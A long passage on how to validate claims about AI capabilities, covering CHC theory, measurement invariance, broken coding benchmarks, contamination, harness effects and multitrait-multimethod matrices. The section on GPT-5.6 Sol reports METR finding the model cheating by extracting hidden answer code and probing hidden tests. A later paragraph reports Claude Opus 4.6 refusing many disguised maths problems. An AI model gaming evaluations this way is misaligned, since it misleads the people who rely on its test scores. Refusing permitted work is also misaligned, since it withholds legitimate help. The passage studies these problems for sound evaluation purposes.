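Even with a mature theory, researchers have to choose which reasoning tasks to include. Freiesleben names inductive tasks, deductive tasks such as syllogisms, and planning tasks that require search over several steps. *Intelligence across humans and machines* gives the standard CHC components of fluid reasoning as induction, general sequential reasoning (working from given premises step by step) and quantitative reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which adapts CHC theory to AI, lists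 deduction, induction, planning, theory of mind (working out what others believe) and adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback). All three lists include induction and some form of deduction, but they differ on the rest. A model could therefore do well on the tasks in one list and have a serious gap on those in another.

M's developer has to make the same choice. Suppose the developer claims that M can work out what follows from rules and facts stated in English, and can find plans that satisfy them. The claim covers the version released on 1 March, with no outside tools and one attempt per question. Its components are deduction, which R1 tests, and planning, which R2 tests. The developer also excludes discovering unstated rules, interpreting images and anything that requires specialist knowledge. One could fairly object that reasoning without induction is hardly general.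 If the developer still uses the word "general", this definition needs to accompany the claim wherever it appears.

### Relations to other abilities

In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time) and be independent of emotional intelligence. A reasoning benchmark whose scores correlated with models' emotional intelligence would then be suspect.

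The expected independence shows why predicting only the sign of a correlation is not enough. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) mentions a proposal to add emotional intelligence to CHC as a broad ability. If emotional intelligence and reasoning both belong under *g*, they should correlate. With invented links of 0.7 from *g* to reasoning and 0.5 from *g* to emotional intelligence, the predicted correlation is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A researcher who expected independence would count an observed 0.35 as a failure of the benchmark, while one who expected this correlation would count it as a success, and both would cite CHC.

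The theory is also less unified than its name suggests. According to McGrew, who did much to spread the name, the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label in 1999, mainly to make it easier to talk about two overlapping test projects. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that corresponds to no real ability. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he admitted that it might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories". An evaluator who borrows "the CHC network" should therefore say whether *g* is part of it, particularly as researchers also disagree about what a general factor in models' scores would mean.

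Some critics have called the evidence for CHC circular because researchers designed the Woodcock–Johnson tests, a widely used set of ability tests, around the theory and then used data from them to confirm it. McGrew accepts that this criticism had some force in the early years but considers it moot today. Among other evidence, he cites an analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the theory's classification of all but one of 66 tests. Evidence from benchmarks could easily become circular in the same way. If M's developer tried ten planning tests and chose R2 because it correlated best with R1, their correlation would no longer be evidence of much.

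### A human theory applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* is the most ambitious attempt so far to borrow the human theory. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test of AGI should start from the abilities psychologists have found in humans. They derive ten domains from CHC, give each 10% of the total score, and adapt human tests to score OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

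| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new information between sessions. Within reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. A developer who tested only deduction and planning would have reported a perfect score for reasoning.

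The total depends heavily on which domains count. If an evaluator counted only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, GPT-5 would have 36 of 40 points, or 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one option among many, and they recommend reporting the whole profile because a total can hide a severe weakness. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia.

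They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strength to compensate for a weakness. A model that can't store new memories may seem to remember a project because its user pastes the whole history into every request. A model that recalls facts unreliably may do well with a search engine. These cases are a good reason to name the system exactly in the first step of a specification, since a claim that holds for M with a search engine may not hold for M without one.

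*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several definitions of AGI, usefully distinguishes CHC's independent origin from the discretionary choices made in applying it to AI. Nobody devised CHC to reach a verdict about AI, but the decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and set the passing standard came later and need to be disclosed. The paper also criticizes the CHC-based definition for leaving open whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

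A more basic limitation is that Hendrycks and colleagues borrow CHC's list of abilities without testing the relations among them. CHC rests on correlations across large numbers of people. Two models are too few to show whether models that reason better also tend to have better working memory, though their scores can show that each model is uneven across abilities. *A Definition of AGI* therefore gives M's developer useful component tasks but little evidence that those tasks belong together in a model.

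### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to borrowing more fundamentally. They argue that an LLM's score on a human test should not be read as a measure of a human trait. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may likewise give a number, but the robot has no pulse to measure. Psychologists calibrate human tests on a particular human population, which doesn't include LLMs. The trait itself may not carry over either, because psychologists arrived at it by studying beings with bodies and social lives.

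The technical condition at issue is measurement invariance, which requires a score to mean the same thing in two populations. Sühr and colleagues use William Meredith's definition of 1993. Let X be the test score, ξ the trait, and g a group of test-takers. Then X is invariant with respect to g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score and every level y of the trait, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, once you know how much of the trait a test-taker has, learning which group it belongs to should tell you nothing more about its likely score.

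Researchers usually check this with a model of each item:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ (the loading) measures how strongly the trait affects the answer, and εᵢ is noise. If the loadings or baselines differ between groups, full invariance fails. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

Some invented numbers for R1 illustrate what can go wrong, using the whole score instead of a single item. Suppose a person's expected score is 50 + 12ξ, and a model's is 65 + 12ξ because models have seen many similar puzzles in training. M's 85% corresponds to ξ = 35/12, or about 2.9, on the human equation, but to 20/12, or about 1.7, on the model equation. Comparing M's score with people's would therefore overstate M's ξ considerably. M's 15-point lead over N, the invented model that scored 70%, is a difference of 1.25 in ξ on either equation, so equal loadings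 are enough to compare the two models. If the loading for models were 4 instead of 12, the same lead would be a difference of 3.75.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. Psychologists use one of its items, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things," to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%. Eighteen items dropped out of the analysis because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

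This comparison is suggestive, but the two samples vary for different reasons. The 470 people are different individuals, whereas the 100 runs come from one model and differ only because it generates text with some randomness. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. An item that fails to distinguish between runs of GPT-4 might still distinguish GPT-4 from other models.

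Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score a lot by training it further on legal texts, but Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that this would raise the model's general intelligence. This problem matters more for M than the comparison with humans does, because an evaluator who correlates R1 with R2 across dozens of models assumes that R1 works in roughly the same way for all of them.

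### What 50 models' questionnaire answers have in common

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) studied differences between models directly by giving 45 human questionnaires, on topics such as personality, emotion and values, to 50 LLMs. Each request contained one statement and its response scale, and the model had to answer with a number. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for principal components, weighted combinations of the scores that capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

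The first component explained 47.1% of the variance across 45 questionnaires, even though psychologists designed them to measure many different things. The second component explained only 12.0%. Thirty-two of the questionnaires correlated with the first component above 0.5 in absolute value.

To find out what the dimension was, Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. Models disagreed less about some statements under this instruction, and a score that gave most weight to those statements correlated 0.864 with the first component. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated six properties of the statements' content. Models at one end of the dimension tended to endorse statements about inner experience, while those at the other end tended to endorse statements that present the respondent in a good light. The six properties accounted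 for only 22.1% of the variance in how strongly statements were related to the component, so this interpretation is partial, as Plisiecki and colleagues say.

A model might score low on an anxiety questionnaire because its training discourages it from claiming feelings of any kind. Its score would then reveal little about anxiety, however well psychologists had validated the questionnaire on people.

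The result doesn't transfer directly to reasoning tests, because a puzzle has a right answer and a model can't solve it by presenting itself favourably. The study also used a single score per questionnaire, which lost any finer distinctions within it. But the study shows that tests with different names can largely share one source of variation among models, and that this can't be predicted from how the tests perform with humans. M's developer should allow for the same possibility with R1, R2, K1 and K2.

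### Borrowing a human theory or building one for models

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI, based on dimensions along which models actually differ. Some human traits, such as anxiety or trust, may be meaningless for LLMs, and some useful traits of LLMs may have no human counterpart. Researchers who study models also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change how a model is trained or the questions it is asked and observe the effect.

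They acknowledge that basic questions remain open. Nobody has settled whether one model corresponds to an individual or to a population. It's also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500, but many of them derive from a handful of original models. Models also change so quickly that a test calibrated on this year's may not suit next year's. A developer who wants to make a claim about M this month can't wait for these answers.

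Freiesleben would start from the human theory, mostly because a definition drawn from human psychology at least matches what people take the word "reasoning" to mean. He grants that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a model than in a person, in which case researchers will have to revise the network.

The two positions are closer than the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper implies. They too say that a claim about a trait with a clear human analogue must make sense within the networks established for humans, and that giving an old word a new meaning would mislead people. But they reject the assumption that the human network already holds for models. A sensible policy is therefore for developers who use a word like "reasoning" to treat the human relations as hypotheses and test them on models, and for those who find a new regularity in how models behave to give it a new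 name and build its network from scratch.

For M, this means borrowing the structure of CHC but not its numerical estimates. CHC, a theory of human abilities, suggests that deduction and planning belong together and that factual knowledge is a separate ability. Only data from models can show how strongly these abilities are related across models.

### Four predictions about M

The last step is to say what would count against the claim. Sühr and colleagues follow Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, who held that a good theory should face "grave danger" of refutation. They describe an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks do well on it. That prediction could hardly fail, because the benchmarks would correlate even if they all mainly reflected how much computing power went into training and none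 measured intelligence. Comparing a model's average score on a personality test with the human average can also be a misleading, low-risk test. Human answers on a five-point scale often average near the middle, and a model that gives the same answer to every question will also average near the middle once the negatively worded items are reverse-scored.

M's developer therefore needs some predictions that would probably fail if the claim were false. The invented network yields four:

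- **P1.** Across models, scores on R1 correlate with scores on R2, the planning test with free responses.
- **P2.** R1 and R2 correlate more strongly with each other than either does with K1, the multiple-choice knowledge test, or K2, the free-response one.
- **P3.** R1 predicts success at workplace scheduling beyond what K1 predicts.
- **P4.** M's accuracy falls as puzzles require more inference steps, but doesn't change when someone changes the names in them.

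P1 is the weakest prediction because it is the same kind that IntelliBench's makers offered. P2 is riskier because R1 has the same four-option format as K1, while R2 does not. If skill at multiple-choice tests drives the scores, R1 should agree best with K1, and P2 will fail. P3 extends the claim beyond benchmarks to tasks such as drawing up a weekly staff rota that satisfies every constraint a manager has set. Only P4 concerns M alone, so an evaluator can test it without any other model.

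The evaluator then attaches rough sizes to the predictions. For P1 and P2, these come from the invented network, where the correlation is 0.64 between R1 and R2 and about 0.19 between reasoning and knowledge tests. If the true correlation is 0.64, a sample of 40 unrelated models will usually give a figure between about 0.41 and 0.79, so a result below 0.4 would be surprising. For P4, if M gets each inference right 97% of the time and a single error makes the final answer wrong, accuracy should be about 91% on three-step puzzles (0.97³), 83% on six-step puzzles and 74% on ten-step ones.

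| Prediction | Expected result | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | R1–R2 correlation near 0.64 | Below 0.4 across 40 models |
| P2 | Reasoning–knowledge correlations near 0.19 | Any of the four as high as R1–R2 |
| P3 | R1 and K1 together explain clearly more of the variation in scheduling success than K1 alone | A gain of less than 10 percentage points |
| P4 | About 91%, 83% and 74% at three, six and ten steps; no change with new names | Flat accuracy across steps, or a drop of more than 3 points with new names |

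These thresholds are partly arbitrary. Another evaluator might demand 0.5 for P1 or tolerate a drop of 5 points for P4, and either choice would be defensible if made before running the models. The evaluator also has to fix the list of models in advance, because dropping a few after seeing their scores can probably make P1 come true. Forty variants of the same few original models carry much less information than 40 independent ones.

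## Checking that the score reflects performance on the task

All four predictions about M depend on test scores, and faulty scores can make a correct prediction fail, so an evaluator has to check the scores before using them. In psychology, a test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that isn't random error. Suppose error-free scores on R1 and R2 would correlate at 0.64, as predicted, but careless scoring cuts each test's reliability to 0.6. The expected correlation then falls to 0.64 × √(0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.38. The evaluator agreed to count anything below 0.4 against the claim, so P1 would probably fail, and the cause would be the scoring rather than the models' reasoning.

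Faulty scores can also make a false prediction succeed. If some developers trained their models on both tests and others on neither, R1 and R2 would correlate strongly even if skill at puzzles were unrelated to skill at planning.

A score can misrepresent performance on the task because of the choice of items, the answer key, the scoring rule, sampling error, contamination, or confusion about which system took the test.

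### Items, answer keys and scoring rules

How R1's makers chose its 400 puzzles affects what M's 85% means. If they kept only puzzles that an older model had failed, M would probably do better on ordinary puzzles. If they took all 400 from one puzzle book, the score is weak evidence of how M would do on other kinds of puzzles. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has a similar limit. It tests whether models can fix reported problems in software, and all 500 of its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects.

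Answer keys contain mistakes. If R1's key were wrong for 20 puzzles, a model that solved all 400 would score 95%. A model that scored 100% would have to match the key's mistakes, which would suggest that it had seen the key.

The scoring rule decides what earns a point. R1 gives a point for the right option even if M guessed it. If M either solves a puzzle or picks at random among four options, the share it solves, *k*, satisfies

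k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.85

so k = (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80. M would have solved 320 puzzles and guessed 20 of the other 80 correctly. The correction depends on how M guesses. If M could always rule out two wrong options, *k* would be only 0.70. Applying the same correction to every model changes neither their ranking nor the correlation between R1 and R2, so it matters mainly for claims about how many puzzles M can solve.

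### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Programming benchmarks usually grade a model's code with automated tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required particular details of the solution, and those for 18.8% checked for features that the task description didn't mention. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

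OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no correct solution could pass those 82 and the other tasks were sound, a model could score at most 83.6% by solving tasks. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the remaining failures were weak evidence of the models' limits.

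OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these under human supervision and confirmed 200, while a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Another audit, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable.

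The flaws in SWE-bench Pro can lower or raise a score. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that incomplete ones pass. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers' review left only 482 tasks that nobody had judged broken. A model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks that someone had judged broken, perhaps because the tests were weak or because it guessed or remembered hidden requirements.

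A pass rate of 80.3% therefore doesn't justify the claim that a model can complete four-fifths of such programming tasks. The results still support the narrower claim that models improved on the benchmark's sound tasks, because pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of about 417 tasks, and at most 249 of these were broken. But some of the gain on the sound tasks may not reflect skill. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

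### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring is harder still when a model finds a way to pass without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the measure is not how long the model can run continuously.

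METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks are left without data.

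None of these ways of handling cheating fully solves the problem. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. If cheating counts as success, the score measures whether the model can get past the tests by any means. Discarding the attempts where the model cheated works only if it cheats about equally on tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't, and it may well cheat more on the ones it couldn't.

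The result therefore cannot support a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol can do tasks of a particular length half the time, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based that conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The evaluation does directly support a narrower claim about behaviour, that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheats under these conditions, though METR thinks the instructions may have affected how often it cheated.

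### Sampling error and related items

Even with a correct scoring rule, the score has some random error. M's 85% has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the 400 puzzles are independent. This error comes partly from which puzzles happen to be in R1 and partly from randomness in M's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates the two by splitting the score on each question into the model's average score on that question and a random remainder.

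Suppose M always solves 300 of the puzzles, always fails 20, and solves each of the other 80 half the time. Its score will then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Averaging over many runs removes this variation but only reduces the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.4, because R1 still contains only 400 puzzles.

The independence assumption fails when items share a text, a template or a method of solution. If R1 consisted of 80 templates with five versions each, and M solved either all five versions of a template or none, there would be only 80 independent observations. The standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 80), or 4.0 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 77% to 93%. On two popular benchmarks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* finds that standard errors that account for related questions can be more than three times as large as those that don't.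 Most benchmark makers in Bean and colleagues' review calculated neither kind of standard error when they compared models.

An error of 1.8 points matters more when the models' scores are close together. If scores across 40 models have a standard deviation of 10 points, R1's reliability is about 1 − 1.8²/10², or 0.97. If the evaluator tests only leading models and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability falls to about 0.2, and the differences between their scores are mostly noise.

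### Contamination

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or their answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because many developers train on the public projects that its tasks come from. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and might have hinted at it, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

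GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is similar to a model matching the mistakes in R1's answer key. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is therefore poor evidence that models became better software engineers in those six months. The best model's fixes did pass the tests for about four-fifths of these tasks, but we can't infer the same success rate on unfamiliar code.

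Researchers can sometimes catch a model reciting a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The experimenters gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further questions from the same test sets with their official answers, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake.

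The paper then calculates an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among the four models. The averages of the DeepSeek and Tencent models drop by less than 1.5 points.

The Anti-Hack score is better understood as a lower bound than as an estimate of ability, because ERNIE might have answered some leaked items correctly without having seen them. Dividing it by the share of items that did not leak gives ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining items:

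| Benchmark | Leaked items | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.00% | 3.66% | About 100% |
| OpenBookQA (knowledge and common sense) | 85.4% | 98.60% | 14.20% | About 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.21% | 17.21% | About 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items that it didn't recite. But the method detects only exact copies, so ERNIE may have seen those items too, perhaps reworded. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, citing earlier experiments, that a model can also memorise an item without using the memory to answer it. The leak therefore makes ERNIE's original scores unreliable estimates of its accuracy on new questions, but it doesn't show how far off they are. To find out, an evaluator needs to test ERNIE on questions it hasn't seen.

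### Rewritten items

If nobody can inspect M's training data, an evaluator can rewrite R1's puzzles with new names, settings and wording but the same logic. Suppose M scores 82% on 400 rewritten puzzles. This 3-point drop has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the evaluator treats the two sets as unrelated, so it could easily be due to chance. A score of 70% would be a 15-point drop, about five standard errors, and would suggest that M had relied on memory or on the original wording.

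Rewriting can also make items harder. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right ending for a passage. Even clean models scored about 21 points lower on a paraphrased version than on the original. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a clean model's drop from the suspect model's drop. If a model that had never seen R1 fell 12 points on the rewritten puzzles, only 3 of M's 15 points would need another explanation.

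Xiao and Cheng tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The corrected drop averaged about 19 points for models trained on the original test items and was close to zero for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. The method missed models trained on the paraphrased items. Only a comparison of paraphrases with newly written questions detected those models.

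The best-known test with rewritten items is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They found lower accuracy across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of these models and accounted for the relatedness of versions from the same template. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and after controlling for that, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8.

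This weakens the original conclusion, although it doesn't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score of 85% on 100 original questions has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the retest could have missed a small drop.

More recent models lose little when only names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 1.3 points on GSM-Symbolic and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9. They also rewrote the stories while keeping the numbers and calculations, for instance turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points on rewritten GSM8K questions and 7.6 on rewritten GSM-Symbolic questions. Part of this drop probably arose because they removed many questions on which three other models all agreed, which were likely to be the easy ones.

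Other studies suggest that changes to the questions now affect strong models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies graded changes to the 100 questions on which GSM-Symbolic is based. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording, and only the older GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the questions included distracting material. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition mathematics problems, for example by reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised problems, and these refusals lower its score but are not evidence about its mathematical ability.

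Programming agents appear to be less robust. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares 89 programming tasks with modified versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The comparison includes no uncontaminated model, so some of the drop may be due to the modified tasks being harder.

Contamination distorts comparisons between models less when it affects them all about equally. Xiao and Cheng found that, across 47 public models, most of them now old, rankings on original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A claim that M is better than N could therefore hold even if both scores were inflated. But ERNIE's leaks are much more extensive than those of the models it was ranked against, so evaluators shouldn't assume that contamination is equal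 among newer models.

### Which system took the test

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. Models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and goals. The score compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline.

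In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them carry written notes forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for the model. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

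OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but it reasonably argues that its products use these settings.

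The right harness depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is more informative for a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

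Given these two results, we can't credit the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% to a better model alone. The results support the narrower claim that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, handles almost all of these games efficiently. ARC Prize doesn't consider even the higher score proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which many real problems lack.

The developer's claim is about one version of M, using no outside tools and making one attempt per question. If R1's 85% came from a system that took the most common answer from ten attempts, that score would not be evidence for the claim.

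### The case for releasing item-level data

Outsiders can do few of these checks if a developer publishes only total scores. Suppose M's developer reports 85% on the original puzzles and 82% on the rewritten ones, a net loss of 12 puzzles. Different sets of individual results could produce these same totals. M might have failed 40 puzzles it had previously solved and solved 28 it had previously failed. The standard error of the difference is then about 8 puzzles, and the drop could easily be chance. But if M failed 14 puzzles it had previously solved and solved only 2 it had previously failed, the standard error is about 4 puzzles, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

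*Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should release every benchmark item along with each model's answer and score. With these data, researchers can calculate an item's discrimination, which is the correlation across models between the score on that item and the total score on all the others. A value near zero or below means strong models do no better on the item than weak ones, which may indicate a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. Among 567 items from MMLU, the paper reports one with a discrimination of 0.84 and others on which models that did well on the remaining items tended to do worse.

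Item-level data can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,000 questions from BabiQA meant to test simple deduction. In a typical question, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. The questions formed three clusters based on how the models answered them, and the clusters largely matched the correct answers, such as "mouse" or "wolf". Some models apparently preferred to name certain animals, so part of the difference in their scores came from this preference instead of deduction, which total scores alone would not have shown.

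One objection to publishing items is that it makes contamination more likely. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to companies that already have the data, and that open results help other researchers detect contamination. This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's audit found that models had learned from public SWE-bench tasks, and detecting contamination doesn't undo it. A compromise is to publish each model's result on every numbered item but withhold the wording until the benchmark is retired. Outsiders could then calculate standard errors, item discriminations and paired comparisons. Explaining clusters like those in BabiQA would still require the questions and answers, so independent auditors should have access to the full items while the benchmark is in use.

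## Testing which benchmarks agree and which differ

Suppose an evaluator has run 40 models on R1, R2, K1 and K2, and the scores have passed these checks. The evaluator can now test P1, the prediction that the two reasoning tests correlate across models, and P2, the prediction that they correlate more strongly with each other than with either knowledge test.

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is psychologists' standard way to lay out such correlations. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim describes it as partly an attempt to give researchers the practical method that the nomological network had not provided.

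### Traits, methods and four comparisons

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. The trait is what the tester wants to measure, and the method is the rest of the procedure, such as who gives the ratings or whether the questions are multiple choice. Both influence the scores, so agreement between two tests can be a method effect, meaning that it comes from a shared format or scoring rule rather than a shared trait.

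Method effects can be very large. In data published in 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had probably formed a general impression of each classmate and let it influence every rating, so the 0.74 is weak evidence that courteous children are honest.

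To detect this, researchers need at least two traits and at least two methods, with every trait measured by every method. The matrix contains the correlation between each pair of tests, and Campbell and Fiske make four comparisons:

1. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. This is convergent evidence.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method.
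3. They should also be higher than the correlations between tests of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used. If courtesy is closer to honesty than to poise in pupils' ratings, it should be closer to honesty in the word-association test too.

The last three requirements provide discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even the seemingly trivial one, that two tests of the same trait should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests that share neither trait nor method. For example, a well-known test of social intelligence had subtests on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states. In the figures they reprint, these subtests correlated at 0.28 on average with one another and at 0.33 on average with subtests of general mental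 alertness that used a different kind of task. The figures therefore give no evidence that the social subtests measured a separate ability.

Few of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected met all four requirements, though some traits did well. In one matrix, trainee psychologists were rated by staff, teammates and themselves. The three sets of assertiveness ratings correlated with each other at between 0.46 and 0.71, while no group's assertiveness ratings correlated above 0.37 with its ratings of any of four other traits.

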